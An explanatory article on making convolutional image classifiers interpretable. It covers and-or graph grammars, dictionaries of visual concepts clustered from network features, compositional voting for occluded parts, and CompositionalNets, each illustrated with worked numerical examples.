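# Interpretable convolutional networks built from visual concepts and and-or graphs

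## Convolutional networks, object parts and and-or graphs

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that recognises what an image shows by applying the same small learned filters at every position, layer after layer. CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012. They are accurate, but it is hard to find out why a network gave a particular answer. Since about 2015, several research groups have tried to make CNNs inspectable by expressing the networks' computations as object parts and rules for combining them. For example, two wheels and a frame in the right places make a bicycle. Some groups build a dictionary of "visual concepts", recurring patterns in a network's internal features that often match one object part. Others use an and-or graph, a diagram of how parts combine and where alternatives exist, and either attach it to a trained network or build the network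 in the graph's shape.

### What a CNN computes

A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position in the image, the computer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The total is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Sliding one filter across the whole image gives a grid of totals, called a channel. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, so its output is a stack of channels, called a feature map. The numbers at one position across all the channels form a feature vector. *AOGNets* (Li, Song and Wu, 2017) gives the size of a feature map as channels by height by width. A map with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid holds 196 feature vectors of 512 numbers each. The next layer applies its own filters to this map instead of to the pixels.

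The vocabulary is older than the success of the networks. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, describe a detector from the years just before CNNs took over. They define a feature map as an array of feature vectors computed from a dense grid of locations, and the response of a filter F at position (x, y) of a map G as

Σ F[x′, y′] · G[x + x′, y + y′],

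where the sum runs over the cells (x′, y′) of the filter and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A CNN layer computes the same sum. The difference lies in where G comes from: people designed the features in the older detector, whereas training sets the filters of every layer in a CNN.

Each feature vector depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer covers 5 by 5, because each of its inputs already covers 3 by 3 pixels. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes the receptive field grow faster, and a feature near the top can depend on most of the image. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out that the actual receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one calculated from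 the filter sizes. This matters because researchers usually show what a feature stands for by cutting out the matching image patch, and they have to decide how large to make it.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write the recognition pipeline as ŷ = g(f(x)), where the backbone f turns the image x into features and the classifier head g turns the features into a category. They report that most interpretability research has studied the features and the head, and has only begun to examine the inside of the backbone.

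Training adjusts all the filters together to reduce errors in the final answer, but it does not require each filter to respond to something a person could name. According to Zhang and Zhu, a filter in a high layer usually responds to a mixture of patterns, such as the head and the tail of an animal. A good test score also does not show that the network uses sensible evidence. Zhang and Zhu describe a network that was trained to label faces as wearing lipstick but relied on features around the eyes. Covering the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the lipstick score.

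### The and-or graph

The standard account of the and-or graph in vision comes from Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*. They borrowed the idea of a grammar from linguistics: a short list of rules that generates a very large number of valid sentences, or in this case valid arrangements of parts. Their graph has three types of node:

- An AND node breaks a thing into components that belong together. It corresponds to a rule such as A → BCD.
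- An OR node is a switch between alternatives, as in B → E | F.
- A terminal node has no further breakdown. It is where the graph touches the image, or the features computed from it.

To interpret a particular image, the computer starts at the top, keeps one alternative at each OR node it reaches, keeps all the children of each AND node, and stops at the terminals. The nodes it keeps form the parse tree. Zhu and Mumford also draw sideways links between nodes for relations such as relative position and call the result a parse graph.

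A bicycle makes a convenient example, because it looks so different from the side and from the front. Suppose the top node is an OR node, "bicycle", with two children, "side view" and "front view". The side view is an AND node with three terminals: a wheel, another wheel and a frame. Each terminal gets a score for how well the features at its best position match the part, and the AND node adds up the scores and subtracts a penalty if the parts sit away from their expected places. With made-up numbers:

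| Alternative | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Side view | wheel 2.0 + wheel 1.5 + frame 1.0 − displacement 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Front view | (total only) | 2.5 |

The OR node takes the higher score, so the program reports a bicycle seen from the side, with a score of 4.0. The parse tree records the reasons for this result: the choice of view, the position of each part, each part's contribution to the score and the penalty for misalignment. A reader can also work out what would have changed the result. If a parked car hid the first wheel and the wheel's score fell to zero, the side view would total 2.0 and the program would report the front view instead.

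However, the tree does not show why the first wheel scored 2.0. If the terminal takes its features from a CNN, only the steps above the terminals are readable, and the rest of the computation is as opaque as before.

The arithmetic in the example is close to that of a real bicycle model trained by Felzenszwalb and colleagues. The model has two components, one for side views and one for frontal and near-frontal views. Each component has a coarse filter for the whole object and filters for its parts at twice the resolution. For every part, the program finds the placement with the highest filter score after subtracting a deformation penalty, a quadratic function of the part's displacement from its usual position. The component's score is the sum of these results and the coarse filter's score, and the model's score is the higher of the two component scores. The parts in the side-view component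 could shift far enough to match a bicycle doing a wheelie. Later graphs built on CNN features also added scores at AND nodes and took the maximum at OR nodes, including the detector described in *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2017).

Probabilities lead to much the same procedure. In Zhu and Mumford's account of a basic stochastic grammar, every alternative at an OR node has a probability, and the probabilities at one node sum to 1. The probability of a parse tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable tree is again the one with the highest total. Given images with hand-made parse trees, the best estimate of an alternative's probability is how often it occurs. If 30 of 40 bicycles face sideways, the side view gets 0.75.

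Grammars attract researchers partly because they are compact. Zhu and Mumford give an example with 10 AND nodes, 30 OR nodes and 81 terminals that can produce 531,441 configurations, though some may repeat. Song, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminatively Trained And-Or Tree Models for Object Detection*, counted the ways to divide a square grid into rectangular parts. For a 3 by 3 grid, 35 terminals and 48 AND nodes cover 319 configurations. For a 5 by 5 grid, 224 terminals and 600 AND nodes cover nearly 77 million. Categories can also share nodes. For example, cars and trucks can share the nodes for wheels.

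### Image grammars before CNNs

Researchers were trying to parse images in the 1960s and 1970s, most systematically in K. S. Fu's school of "syntactic pattern recognition". According to Zhu and Mumford, the main obstacle was that programs could not reliably convert raw pixels into the symbols that the grammar rules operate on. Work on image grammars then largely stopped for about 25 years.

Part of the revival came from Brown University. Bienenstock, Geman and Potter, in *Compositionality, MDL Priors, and Object Recognition*, proposed building objects by repeatedly combining simple elements under syntactic restrictions. Geman, Potter and Chi (2002) continued this programme in *Composition systems*, and Jin and Geman (2006), in *Context and Hierarchy in a Probabilistic Image Model*, applied it to reading Massachusetts licence plates. Their system had about 500,000 units, called bricks, which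 represented strokes, characters, strings and whole plates. Each active brick selected one permitted set of lower bricks as its parts, much as an OR node chooses among AND nodes. On 385 images, the system read more than 98% of plates correctly and never reported a plate that was not there. A random sample suggested that accuracy would drop to around 90% without the terms for how the parts fit together.

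But they had built the machine by hand, and they thought learning its structure from data would be enormously difficult. Licence plates are also among the most regular visual objects. For general objects, Zhu founded an institute in China with a full-time annotation team. By the time of the 2006 paper, it had parsed more than 500,000 images and video frames, covering 280 object categories.

Later systems needed less annotation. Song and colleagues annotated only a box around each whole object. Their program clustered the training examples to find the alternatives under the top OR node, such as different viewpoints, and then searched the graph for the best division into parts. On cars in the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, it reached an average precision (a standard score for detectors) of 57.1%, against 54.2% for a deformable part model of the kind Felzenszwalb's team had developed. Both systems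 represented the image with histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed feature that summarises the directions of edges in each small cell.

CNNs then overtook explicit part models and and-or graphs in object detection. Wu and colleagues describe the newer methods as "less transparent but much more accurate". Li and colleagues find it puzzling that grammar models often perform worse than neural networks despite their clearer structure and better theoretical prospects. Felzenszwalb and colleagues had already offered a partial explanation. They observed that simple models had long outperformed sophisticated ones in vision, speech recognition and machine translation, partly because rich models are hard to train. The training data doesn't label the positions of parts, so training has to estimate them while also learning what the parts look like.

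If weak features and difficult training held grammars back, it makes sense to keep the learned features of a CNN and put the grammar on top of them or inside the network. The designers of combined systems do this because they want the network's accuracy and a structure that a person can follow. Some also hope to need less training data.

### Learning from few examples, and two routes to an explanation

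Few-shot learning means learning new categories, or new parts, from a handful of labelled examples. In a "5-way 1-shot" test, a program is given one labelled image from each of five new categories and must then sort further images among the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Supporters of grammars have long expected them to do well at few-shot learning, because a new object may be a new arrangement of familiar parts. Zhu and Mumford estimated that 20 to 100 training examples would be needed per category, which was a small number in 2006 but is many more than a 1-shot test provides.

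A model is interpretable by construction if its own computation is meant to be readable. An opaque model can instead be explained afterwards with a second method, such as a heat map that colours the image regions to which the output is most sensitive. Wan and colleagues call these two approaches self-interpretable and post-hoc. The bicycle example is self-interpretable down to its terminals, because the sum in the table is the calculation that produced the answer. A heat map comes from a separate procedure, so it can be wrong about the network it describes. An and-or graph extracted from a trained CNN is a post-hoc explanation if the CNN still makes the decision, but a self-interpretable model if the graph's scores determine the decision. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of interpretability is universally accepted.

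Three groups have done much of the research, and they disagree about where to put the interpretable structure. Alan Yuille's group, now at Johns Hopkins University, holds that a trained CNN already contains part-like visual concepts and that a classifier can use them directly. Song-Chun Zhu and Quanshi Zhang, both at the University of California, Los Angeles when they wrote their 2018 survey, also start from a trained network, but they separate the mixed patterns in its filters and organise them into a graph. Tianfu Wu, who worked with Zhu on the 2013 and-or tree detector, moved to North Carolina State University, where his group builds the grammar into the network and trains the two together. Critics doubt the premise that the three groups share. They argue that a set of image patches that all look like wheels does not establish that the feature behind them means "wheel", or that the network's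 decision depends on it.

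## The case for reading parts out of a trained network

Alan Yuille's group leaves the filters of a trained CNN unchanged. If the network already represents parts as patterns across many channels, researchers can get an inspectable model without designing a special network. They only need to extract the patterns, number them, and classify images by which patterns occur where.

### Patterns across channels

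Single channels can mislead. Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to wheels and dinner plates and another that responds to wheels and headlights. Neither has a clear meaning on its own, but a wheel gives the feature vector (1, 1), a plate (1, 0) and a headlight (0, 1), so the two numbers together separate all three. Real layers have hundreds of channels and room for many more such patterns. A network full of mixed filters, like those Zhang and Zhu described, could therefore still represent parts.

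Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested this idea on six types of vehicle. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. They grouped similar feature vectors into clusters, which they called visual concepts, and looked at the image patches behind each one. By their rough count, about 70% of the visual concepts were "tight", meaning that the patches looked alike, compared with about 30% of single filters. The visual concepts also detected labelled parts better than the best single filters.

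Fong and Vedaldi (2018), who were outside the group, reached a similar view in *Net2Vec* by working in the opposite direction. They started with named concepts and expressed each one as a combination of filter responses. Most concepts required several filters, and many filters helped represent several concepts.

This is good evidence that single channels are the wrong unit, but weaker evidence that clusters are the right one. A clustering program will return clusters from any data, and people judge largely by eye whether the patches in a cluster look alike. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, conceded that the early studies of visual concepts were "fairly impressionistic". They roughly pictured a CNN as a dictionary of templates for image patterns. They found the final layers harder to interpret, but thought it plausible that those layers base their output on the templates.

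### Building the dictionary

Deng, Liu and colleagues make the fullest use of the dictionary as a classifier in *Unleashing the Potential of CNNs for Interpretable Few-Shot Learning* (2017). Their program first divides every feature vector by its length, leaving only its direction, which is the relative strength of the channels. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, and both become (0.6, 0.8). Wang and colleagues had found in 2015 that this step was critical for clusters but made little difference to single filters. They suggested that a feature vector's direction carries the visual information, not its length.

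Next, the program pools the vectors from all the images and discards the record of which image and position each came from. A wheel at the bottom left of one photograph can then join the same cluster as a wheel at the bottom right of another. A later stage reintroduces position.

Vectors of length 1 all end on the surface of a sphere, and similar patterns lie close together on it. Deng and colleagues describe these points with a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions. A von Mises-Fisher distribution is the spherical counterpart of a bell curve: a round patch of points, densest at the centre and thinning out evenly on all sides. Its density at a feature vector f is

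C(κ) · exp(κ μ · f),

where μ is the mean direction, κ is the concentration (a high value means a tight patch) and C(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For vectors of length 1, μ · f is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A mixture adds up many such patches, each with its own mean direction, concentration and share of the points.

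The program fits the mixture by repeatedly working out how strongly each vector belongs to each cluster, then moving each cluster's mean direction towards the vectors that belong to it. For example, if two equally common clusters have κ = 10 and a vector's cosines with their mean directions are 0.9 and 0.6, the vector belongs 95% to the first cluster, because e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁶) is about 0.95.

The 2015 study used K-means, a simpler method that assigns each vector wholly to the nearest centre. The two methods are closely related because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2μ · f, so the nearest centre is also the one with the highest cosine. Deng and colleagues found that the choice between them hardly affected accuracy. According to *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), another paper from Yuille's group, one advantage of the newer method is that its membership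 formula is the same as softmax, a standard neural-network operation. The concepts can therefore be added to the network as an extra layer of units. But when the group trained those units and the network's own filters together, the features risked collapsing to a trivial solution, which is a practical reason to extract concepts from a network that has already been trained.

Someone still has to choose the number of clusters. In the 2015 study, the program started with as many clusters as the layer had filters and merged those that overlapped, which left 176 concepts for cars and 257 for motorbikes. Deng and colleagues used 200 clusters in their main tests and got similar accuracy with 120 and 300 on one of their datasets.

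After fitting, the program keeps only the mean directions, which are the visual concepts. To see what one stands for, a researcher finds the feature vectors nearest to it and cuts out the matching image patches. One concept in Deng and colleagues' dictionary yields patches showing sofa cushions, another the side windows of trains, and another bicycle wheels. People chose these names after looking at the patches, and the calculation never uses them.

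The choice of layer matters because it determines the size of the patches. VGG-16 shrinks its grid five times, at steps called pooling layers. Patches from the fourth are about the size of a wheel or a headlight, and those from the third are smaller fragments. Patches from the fifth are larger than most labelled parts. They also extend beyond the actual receptive field, so their edges vary and the cluster looks looser than it is.

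The nearest patches also show only a concept's best matches. Wang and colleagues partly allowed for this by printing random samples from the best 500 patches as well as the top six. *DisParQ* (2026), a method for finding part concepts in larger vision models, has an online browser that displays the strongest, typical and weakest matches for each concept.

Clustering is still used on newer networks. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes a von Mises-Fisher mixture with 500 clusters for CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to matching images and captions. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) compares a variant of K-means with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. In its only illustration, which uses ImageNet's grasshopper category, the clusters were easier to label and contained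 patches of antennae, eyes and bodies. However, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) considers it a limitation that each vector is assigned to a single cluster. A patch where a tyre meets the road shows both, but K-means can assign it to only one cluster.

### New categories from a few images

The 2015 method was unsuitable for few-shot learning because it built a separate dictionary for each category from hundreds or thousands of images, and because the CNN's training had already included those categories. Deng and colleagues changed both. For their tests on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of 12 types of rigid object, they removed the related categories from ImageNet and trained VGG-16 on the remaining 956, so that no labelled pictures of the new categories could influence the filters.

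They also combined the few examples of all the new categories before clustering, because one category alone can have too few feature vectors. At the fourth pooling layer, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. With one image per category, a single category would have fewer vectors than the 200 clusters, while 12 categories together have 2,352, or about 12 per cluster. Combining the examples also lets categories share concepts, so that cars and buses can both contribute to a concept for wheels.

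Deng and colleagues were surprised that about five images per category were enough to produce coherent patches. Although the clustering ignores category labels, many of the concepts were concentrated in one or two categories. A concept for table corners occurred on dining tables 58% of the time and on chairs 12% of the time. One for the side windows of boats occurred on boats 57% of the time, and one for bottlenecks occurred on bottles 49% of the time. An even spread over 12 categories would give about 8% each. The team chose these three concepts as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

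### Turning an image into yes/no values

With the dictionary in hand, the program describes an image by asking, at every position p and for every concept v, whether the feature vector is close enough to the concept. It measures closeness by the cosine distance,

d(p, v) = 1 − cosine of the angle between f(p) and μ(v),

and records b(p, v) = 1 if d(p, v) is below a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. When the value is 1, researchers say that the concept "fires" at that position. The full grid of values is the visual-concept encoding. With 196 positions and 200 concepts it has 39,200 entries, nearly all of them 0.

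The threshold needs care. If T is too low, most of the image goes undescribed. If T is too high, several concepts fire everywhere and the description says little. Deng and colleagues track this with two quantities:

- Coverage is the share of positions where at least one concept fires.
- The firing rate is the average number of concepts that fire per position.

If 1, 2, 0 and 1 concepts fire at four positions, the coverage is 0.75 and the firing rate is 1. The ideal is high coverage with a firing rate near 1, so that most positions get exactly one concept. For each test, the program tries values of T in steps of 0.001 and uses the smallest one that gives the few training images an average coverage of at least 0.8.

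*Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* uses an earlier version of the encoding, with ordinary distance instead of cosine distance. At a threshold of about 0.7, most positions on the vehicles activated a small number of concepts, about one on average. At much lower thresholds most positions activated none, and at higher thresholds many activated three or more. The best threshold was nearly the same for all six vehicle types, which suggests that a short list of concepts can describe most of an object without a special setting for each category.

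Reducing a distance to yes or no discards information. Deng and colleagues argue that with so few examples, much of that information is noise, and in their comparison the yes/no values gave better accuracy than the distances.

### Two classifiers

Deng and colleagues built two classifiers on the encoding. The simpler one compares a new image with every training example and gives it the category of the most similar one. A strict comparison would fail if a wheel moved by one grid cell, so the measure tolerates small shifts. For encodings b and b′, it is

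K(b, b′) = ½ · (share of firings in b with a match in b′ + share of firings in b′ with a match in b),

where a match means that the same concept fires within a small neighbourhood of the same position. Suppose b has four firings, of which three have a match, and b′ has six, of which three have a match. The similarity is ½ · (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.625. The formula counts in both directions for a good reason. An image in which every concept fired everywhere would match all the firings of any other image, but most of its own firings would go unmatched. A reader can check the result by listing the matched concepts.

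The other classifier combines the examples of a category into one model. For each position and concept, it estimates the chance θ(p, v) that the concept fires there in an image of that category. The likelihood of a new encoding is then

L(b | θ) = ∏ [ b(p, v) · θ(p, v) + (1 − b(p, v)) · (1 − θ(p, v)) ],

where the product runs over all positions and concepts. Each factor is θ if the concept fires and 1 − θ if it does not. The program computes this for every category and picks the highest.

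Multiplying the factors is correct only if the firings are independent of one another within a category, an assumption known as naive Bayes. This assumption lets the model use 39,200 separate probabilities per category instead of one for every possible combination of 39,200 yes/no values, which would be too many to estimate from any amount of data. Even the separate probabilities are hard to estimate from one example, because each would come out as 0 or 1 and a single mismatch would make the whole product 0. The program therefore blurs each concept's probabilities across neighbouring positions with a Gaussian filter.

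A small example has two positions and two concepts. Concept A fires at position 1 and concept B fires at position 2, and nothing else fires. The candidates are a bicycle and a monitor, with these chances of firing:

| Position and concept | Fires in the image? | Chance for bicycle | Chance for monitor | Factor for bicycle | Factor for monitor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
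| 1, B | no | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| 2, A | no | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 |
| 2, B | yes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 |

The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.403 for the bicycle and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.067 for the monitor, so the bicycle is six times as likely to produce this encoding. The ratios in the last column also multiply to six. Each row gives one reason for the answer, and its ratio is the weight of that reason. The largest ratio comes from A firing at position 1. If A had not fired there, that ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, the product would have dropped to 0.64, and the program would have answered "monitor". The program uses these numbers to make its decision, but like the terminals of an and-or graph, they do not show why A fired.

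The independence assumption can also make the ratios less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that several concepts usually respond to different, overlapping regions of the same part. If three concepts fire on one wheel, the model multiplies their ratios as though each were separate evidence. The right category may still score highest, but a ratio of six could represent much weaker support than it appears to.

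A real image has too many factors to read one by one, so Deng and colleagues display them as maps, with one map per concept. Their example uses a concept whose nearest patches mostly show corners of television monitors. In the training images of monitors, it fired chiefly at the upper right. It also fired at the upper right of the test image, where every category except the monitor had a low likelihood. The maps make the reasoning easy to follow, but the example covers only one concept in an image that the program classified correctly.

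Learning a new category requires only clustering and counting, so the same trained network can handle any number of categories and examples. In standard tests, this approach was nearly as accurate as the specialised few-shot methods of the time.

### Voting for the position of a part

In the factorised model, a concept that fails to fire counts against a category that usually contains it. This makes sense when the whole object is in view, but not when a pedestrian is standing in front of the wheel. Yuille's group developed another way of combining concepts, compositional voting, to locate a named part, such as a wheel or a side window, even when something covers it. In this method, missing evidence does not count against a detection.

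*Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest description of voting. Unlike the dictionary, voting needs training images in which people have marked the parts. From these images, the program learns a map of offsets and a measure of evidence for every pair of a concept and a part. The map records how often the centre of the part lies at each displacement from a match, on a 15 by 15 grid. For example, if a concept matches the top of a wheel, the centre of the wheel usually lies slightly below the match. To measure the evidence, the program compares how often a given closeness of match occurs near the part and far away from it, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. A close match that is common near wheels and rare elsewhere gets a high positive value.

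The program then selects 45 supporting concepts for each part. In a new image, each of them adds a vote to the positions where the part ought to be:

vote = 0.3 × evidence + 0.7 × log(frequency of this offset / average frequency).

The score for the part at a position is the sum of the votes, with every negative vote replaced by 0. Wang and colleagues summarise this rule with the proverb that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose the wheel-top concept has evidence of 2.0, and the proposed wheel centre lies at an offset four times as common as the average. The concept's vote is then 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 1.57. The pedestrian's coat covers the place where the hub should appear, so the hub concept would contribute −0.9. The program changes this to 0, and the total stays at 1.57 instead of falling to 0.67.

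Votes can also come from outside the part. In a side view of a car, a headlight can vote for a wheel about 64 pixels across and 48 pixels down from it, so the method can locate a part that is completely hidden. Because these offsets are fixed, the method depends on knowing the object's size, and the program tries each image at ten sizes before choosing one. The method works best with many voters, though more voters make the explanation longer. Cutting the number from 45 to 10 lowered average accuracy by 7.8 percentage points.

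The group could not train the first version as a whole because it consisted of separate hand-designed stages. *DeepVoting* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt it as two extra layers on VGG-16. The first layer compares each feature vector with 256 concepts and sets negative responses to 0. The second applies 15 by 15 filters that replace the offset maps. The concepts are now learned with the rest of the network instead of by clustering, and Zhang and colleagues judged the patches nearest to them to be meaningful as well. In the new voting rule, a missing concept still contributes nothing, but the learned maps contain some negative weights, so a concept that is present can now lower a part's score.

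A researcher can explain a detection by looking up which concepts contributed to it. In one published example, a bird completely covers a car's licence plate, and the program infers the plate's position from several concepts, especially one for the windscreen above it. The picture marks the three highest-scoring concepts, although many more may have contributed.

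## The case for replacing the classifier with a model of parts

Yuille's group next built a classifier that tolerates hidden parts, unlike the factorised model, and needs no part labels, unlike voting. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) replaced the final layers of a CNN with a model of parts and called the result a CompositionalNet. In a longer journal article with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) also argue that the network is interpretable.

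The removed layers are "fully connected", meaning each output depends on every number in the feature map through a separate weight. In VGG-16, each unit in the first of these layers has 25,088 weights, one for each of 512 channels at each of 49 positions, and nothing in training ties any of them to a part of the object.

### From a backup to a replacement

The first version kept the whole CNN. In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019), VGG-16 classified each image first. If it gave its answer a probability of 0.6 or less, a separate part model decided instead. The part model resembled Deng and colleagues' factorised classifier, including its yes/no values for the concepts. The team saw an explicit part model as useful because it can switch off parts that do not fit the image, and can show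 where it found the parts and where something covers the object. But it was worse than the CNN at telling fully visible objects apart, so they kept it as a backup.

This arrangement left a large gap in the explanation, because the part model had no influence on the final answer whenever the CNN was confident.

The part model was also poor at locating the occluder, the object covering the one to be recognized. Later in 2019, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, attributed this to the yes/no values, which lack detail that helps to separate an object from whatever is in front of it. Yes/no values also block training, because a small change in a feature usually leaves them unchanged, which gives the training procedure no information about which way to adjust the weights. Deng and colleagues had found that yes/no values worked better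 with a few images per category, but keeping the detail helped with a full training set.

### From features to a score

A CompositionalNet keeps the CNN's convolutional layers as its backbone and works with the real-valued features. It first measures how well every feature vector matches every concept. For position p and concept v, the match ℓ(p, v) is the von Mises-Fisher density from the clustering stage, which rises exponentially with the dot product μ(v) · f(p). A 1 by 1 CNN filter, which covers a single grid cell, computes the same kind of dot product. The program can therefore slide each concept over the feature map as a filter and apply the exponential to the result, producing a map of where the image matches that concept. Kortylewski and colleagues fixed the concentration κ at 30, which makes the matches very selective. If a feature vector has a cosine of 0.7 with one concept and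 0.5 with another, the first match is e⁶, or about 400 times, as strong as the second.

Next, the program compares the matches with what usually appears at each position. Every class has a few pose models, normally four, and every pose model has a set of weights α(p, v) for each position. The weights at one position add up to 1 and describe which concepts tend to occur there. The likelihood of the feature vector at that position is

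Σ α(p, v) · ℓ(p, v),

where the sum runs over all concepts. Suppose the position is where a car's front wheel belongs in a side view, with weights of 0.8 for a wheel concept and 0.2 for a road concept. If the wheel match is 400 times as strong as the road match, the likelihood is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 1 = 320.2, counting the road match as 1. At a position below the car, where the weights might be 0.01 for wheel and 0.99 for road, the same feature vector would get 0.01 × 400 + 0.99 × 1 = 4.99. A wheel in the right place is worth about 64 times as much as a wheel in the wrong one.

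These weights differ from the probabilities in the factorised model, which treated all the concepts at a position as separate pieces of evidence. Here the concepts are alternative descriptions of one feature vector, so three wheel concepts that match at the same position no longer count three times. The model still double counts evidence from neighbouring positions, because one wheel can cover several cells and the model multiplies their likelihoods.

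Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum over positions, which is the score of one pose. The score of the class is the highest of its pose scores. A class needs separate poses because a single set of weights describes a fixed layout, whereas a car's tyres are in different places in the side and front views. The team did not label the poses. The 2019 version grouped the training images of each class by the similarity of their concept patterns, then alternated between estimating a model for each group and moving images to the group whose model fitted them best. For buses and bicycles, the four groups roughly matched different viewpoints, and tandems separated from ordinary bicycles.

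### Object against occluder

The model described so far would still give an object a poor score if one of its wheels were hidden. A CompositionalNet reduces this problem by adding a second model, which describes features that don't belong to any object of interest. This model uses the same concepts, but its weights are the same at every position, because an occluder such as a lamp post or a pedestrian can appear anywhere. Kortylewski and colleagues learned five occluder models by clustering features from natural photographs that contained none of the target objects. Some of the five fit plain surfaces best, and others fit textured ones. They chose five as a compromise, since an occluder model has to be general enough to cover whatever the object model can't account for.

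At each position, the program keeps the higher of the object's log-score and the best occluder's log-score. The score of a class is

s = max over poses of Σ max(object, occluder),

where the sum runs over positions. In this made-up example with three positions, each class has only one pose:

| Position | Car | Bicycle | Occluder | Car, with occluder | Bicycle, with occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
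| 1 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −6 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 (hidden) | −2.5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Total | −9 | −7.5 | | −6 | −7.5 |

Without the occluder model, one very bad position lowers the car's total so much that the program reports a bicycle, which has no very bad positions even though it fits none of them well. With the occluder model, position 2 lowers the car's total by 3 instead of 6. The total therefore rises from −9 to −6, and the program reports a car with position 2 hidden.

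The rule is closely related to voting. The occluder's scores are the same for every class, so subtracting them from all the totals does not change the ranking. Each position then contributes the amount by which the object's score exceeds the occluder's, or 0 if it doesn't. The totals become 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 for the car and 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the bicycle. The rule thus applies the earlier principle that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to each position instead of each concept.

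It has a cost. A propeller where a car's bonnet should be is good evidence against a car, but the car model can write it off as an occluder, exactly as it would a pedestrian. How readily this happens depends partly on a number that the designers choose, the prior probability that a position is hidden. In the 2019 version the prior was 0.3 everywhere, so an occluder had to fit better than the object by at least log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, before the program marked a position as hidden. (The scores in the table already include the priors.)

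The occluder's score minus the object's score also gives a map of hidden regions. In the example, the differences are −2, 3 and −1, and only the positive value marks an occluder. The training images don't need outlines of the occluders. The maps were better than those of the yes/no version, although the network had more trouble with textured boxes and real objects than with plain white boxes. Kortylewski and colleagues smoothed the published maps with a median filter, so the raw maps behind the decisions are rougher than the published ones.

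### Three training losses

Clustering supplies the starting values for the concepts, the poses and the weights. Training then adjusts them to reduce the total of three losses, or measures of error. In the journal article by Kortylewski and colleagues, the total is

L = L(class) + γ₁ L(concept) + γ₂ L(parts),

where γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance.

- L(class) is the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy. It is high when the correct class does not score clearly above the others.
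- L(concept) is −Σ log ℓ(p, v), taking only the best-matching concept at each position. Reducing it pulls each concept towards the feature vectors nearest to it.
- L(parts) is −Σ log [Σ α(p, v) · ℓ(p, v)], where the outer sum covers the visible positions and the weights belong to the correct class in its best pose. Reducing it makes the weights match the parts that actually occur at each position.

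The first loss alone would be enough to train a classifier. The other two keep the model generative, meaning that it describes how likely the observed features are for each class as well as which class is likeliest. (It generates feature vectors, though, and cannot draw a picture of a car.)

The distinction matters because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores. Cars and buses both have wheels, so wheels do little to distinguish them. If the weights of both classes drifted away from wheels, both scores would fall together and L(class) would hardly change. But the occluder models are fixed, so they would begin to outscore the class models at positions where a wheel is visible, and the occlusion map would mark that wheel as hidden. L(parts) prevents this by penalising weights that make the visible features unlikely. L(concept) similarly constrains the dictionary.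 Without it, training could move a concept to a direction that separates the classes well but has few real image patches near it, leaving researchers too few examples to interpret the concept.

The conference paper gave L(concept) five times the weight of L(class). It also treated the backbone's filters as trainable and added a fourth loss to keep their weights small. The journal article lists only the concepts and the weights as trainable. Its classifier therefore uses the features of an ordinary CNN, and none of the three losses makes those features easier to understand.

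### What a user can read off

According to Kortylewski and colleagues, a user can see which parts the network detected, which regions it classified as hidden and which viewpoint it chose. These come directly from the scores it calculates. The viewpoint is the one with the highest score, the hidden regions are the positions where the occluder model scored higher than the object model, and the parts are the concepts that contributed most at the remaining positions. The team built CompositionalNets on three different backbones and found similar concepts in each, including an aeroplane's tail fin, the side of a school bus and the top of a bicycle wheel. They selected these examples, so the full dictionaries may overlap less than the examples suggest.

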